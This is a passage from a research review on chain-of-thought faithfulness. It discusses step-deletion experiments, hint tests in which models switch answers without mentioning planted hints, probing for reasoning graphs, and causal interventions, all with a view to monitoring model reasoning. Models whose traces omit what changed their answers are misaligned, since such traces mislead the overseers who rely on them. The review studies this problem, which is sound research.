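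Removing steps provides a separate test. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, and accuracy hardly fell. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly. This shows that the score distinguishes more useful steps from less useful ones, but the deleted half may still have been useful when the model wrote it, since the remaining steps may include results that the deleted ones helped to produce.

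They also trained a model on shortened traces. Its accuracy stayed at 88% on the same kind of problem, while its average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.

Whether a model uses a step seems to depend partly on its internal state, which researchers can change. Zhao and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. When they added this difference to the internal state at a self-check that the model had been ignoring, the model could start to use the check and correct an earlier mistake. The text of the check was the same with and without the addition, so no parser could have distinguished the two cases.

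### Planted hints

Unlike the methods so far, which examine steps that appear in the trace, a hint test looks for an influence that the trace may leave out. Researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a suggested answer in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the professor. Du and colleagues cite two studies, by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), which found that models often follow hints without mentioning them.

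Suppose the prompt for the pens question included a teacher's opinion that the answer is £9, and the model produced a faulty calculation that came to £9. A good parser would link the answer only to that calculation. The graph would describe the text accurately but omit the teacher's opinion, which changed the answer.

In a multiple-choice test, a model may switch to the suggested option by chance, which makes the switch weaker evidence that the hint influenced the answer. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help, and adds wrong answers as hints. The score is the share of switched answers for which a judging model finds that the trace states the hint had an influence.

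Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran hint tests on three small models and found that at least 80% of the switched answers came with no mention of the hint. But they dispute the usual conclusion that such traces are unfaithful, because a trace compresses a complicated computation into a few sentences and so may be incomplete without being false. When they replaced traces that didn't mention the hint with three dots, up to 60% of the answers changed for one model and type of hint, so the traces behind those answers had helped to produce them.

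They also sampled many traces for each question. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares beside the answers.

The distinction between an incomplete trace and a false one is useful, but it is little help to someone monitoring a model, who usually has only one trace to read. If the model mentions the professor in one attempt out of 16, the other 15 traces still omit what changed the answer. The graph a parser builds from a trace can therefore lack one of the causes of the answer, even if the trace helped produce it.

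More recent results suggest that large reasoning models mention hints much more often in their traces than in their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-oss-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. These counts come from a keyword search, so they may include traces that mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the gap between trace and answer varied with the type of hint. It was smallest, at 38.7%, for hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user, and it had no clear relationship with trace length. An analyst who sees only the final answer would therefore miss information in the trace.

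Du and colleagues used their measure of importance to test the effect of a hint. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 descriptions of people's behaviour and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time and only 15% of the responses contained such a step. The hint had nearly settled the answer before the reasoning began, so the reasoning had little effect on it, even in traces that openly mentioned the hint.

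### Looking for a graph inside the model

Researchers can also look for the structure of an argument in the model's internal state by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from that state. If a very simple probe succeeds, the information is present in an accessible form.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles with known proofs, along with mathematics and programming problems. Each proof forms a directed acyclic graph from the given facts to the conclusion. The model received the facts, the rules and one statement from the proof, and probes predicted how deep in the graph the statement was. Other probes predicted how far apart two statements were and whether they were directly linked.

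The probes worked best on the model's middle layers. They did much worse when the model saw a statement without the facts and rules, and failed almost completely when the researchers shuffled the correct labels. As the model wrote its trace, the probes recovered more of the graph in runs that ended with the right answer, but improved little in runs that ended with a wrong one.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether the structure affects the answer by adjusting the model's internal state during reasoning to bring it closer to the correct graph. They used 121 puzzles that the model had originally got wrong and ran each three times. Without adjustment, 47 of the 363 runs succeeded, and with three adjustments, 73 did. On puzzles the model had originally got right, the adjustments made almost no difference.

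These results show that models represent something about how the parts of a problem fit together. They don't show that the links in a trace match the model's computation, because the probes test for links in the known proof, not in the model's own text. A model that solved a puzzle by an unusual route might appear to have a poor graph. The adjustments also used the correct proof as their target, so they gave the model information it may not have found by itself.

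There is similar evidence for individual connectives. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, had two models complete sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" with "able" or "unable". Replacing the internal state at "so" with the one from "yet" in the early and middle layers could reverse the choice. So models respond to connectives when they read, at least in short invented sentences, but they may still write "so" in a trace when the previous step didn't produce the next one.

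### When the model needs the trace

Some researchers reply that traces are more faithful when a model can't do the task without them. Du and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025) for this view. If a problem takes more steps than the model can perform internally, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back, so a trace unrelated to the computation wouldn't help it solve the problem.

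Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this kind of dependence directly. They gave two small models lists of invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and questions that required two to six lookups in a row. The models had to write the result of each lookup. They then prepared a second version of each problem in which one lookup gave a different result, and copied the model's internal state at that result from this version into the original run, without changing the text. If the model used the written step, its final answer should change to one they could predict.

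For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers copied the state to a random position. Changing the original fact in the question worked 83% of the time, so the written steps had nearly as much influence as the facts. Editing the step's text instead of copying the state changed the answer as predicted 88.2% of the time.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much a model relies on its steps, because the edit is visible and the model may follow it. The two estimates could also differ because copying the internal state understates that reliance. The original word remains in the text, and some of its influence may survive in layers that the copied state doesn't affect. The true figure may well lie between the two estimates.

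The results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B complicate the reply. The model's answers changed as predicted 68.4% of the time on problems with two lookups but only 29.7% of the time on problems with six. If need alone determined how much a model relies on its written steps, it should have relied on them at least as much on the longer problems. Apparently, a model must also be able to use what it writes. The task was also artificial, and the instructions required the models to write every step, so the result for Qwen3-4B may not apply to a long trace with false starts and repeated checks.

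Studies of more ordinary problems also partly support the reply. Du and colleagues found that harder problems more often produced consequential steps. With the reasoning mode off, nearly every response to an AIME problem had at least one, while responses to school mathematics problems had fewer. But Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the models could solve without reasoning and still found long stretches of text after the answer had settled, so a trace can be necessary for solving a problem even if some of its steps are not.

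### Comparing text links with causes

A text graph can't show what a model computed, but it can provide specific predictions to test. The link from (4) to (5) implies that changing the 4 to a 5 should turn £8 into £10. This is more informative than a general measure of how much the predictions changed, because the researcher knows in advance what the new result should be. Each pair of steps then falls into one of four groups:

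| | Changing the earlier step changes the later one | No such change |
|---|---|---|
| **Link in the text** | The model probably uses the reason it gives | The model may have another source, or the reason may be decorative |
| **No link in the text** | The annotator may have missed a link, or the text omits an influence | The steps are probably independent |

The two mismatched groups are the most useful to a monitor. If the model reaches £8 regardless of what (4) contains, the analyst can look for another route to the answer, such as an earlier statement of the price. If a seemingly irrelevant remark in the prompt changes the result, the trace omits an influence, as in the hint tests.

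The graph also reduces the work such experiments require, because only a small fraction of the pairs in a long trace are linked. Researchers could test the linked pairs and a similar number of unlinked pairs the same distance apart, which would deal with the main weakness in the comparison with attention scores. The 31 traces that Lee and colleagues annotated by hand would be a good place to start, because they come from an open-weight model and their annotations don't depend on an automatic annotator. Researchers could also break the results down by label. "Infer" links between calculations might pass the test much more often than links from a result to a check of it, and analysts would then know which parts of a graph to treat as evidence about the model.
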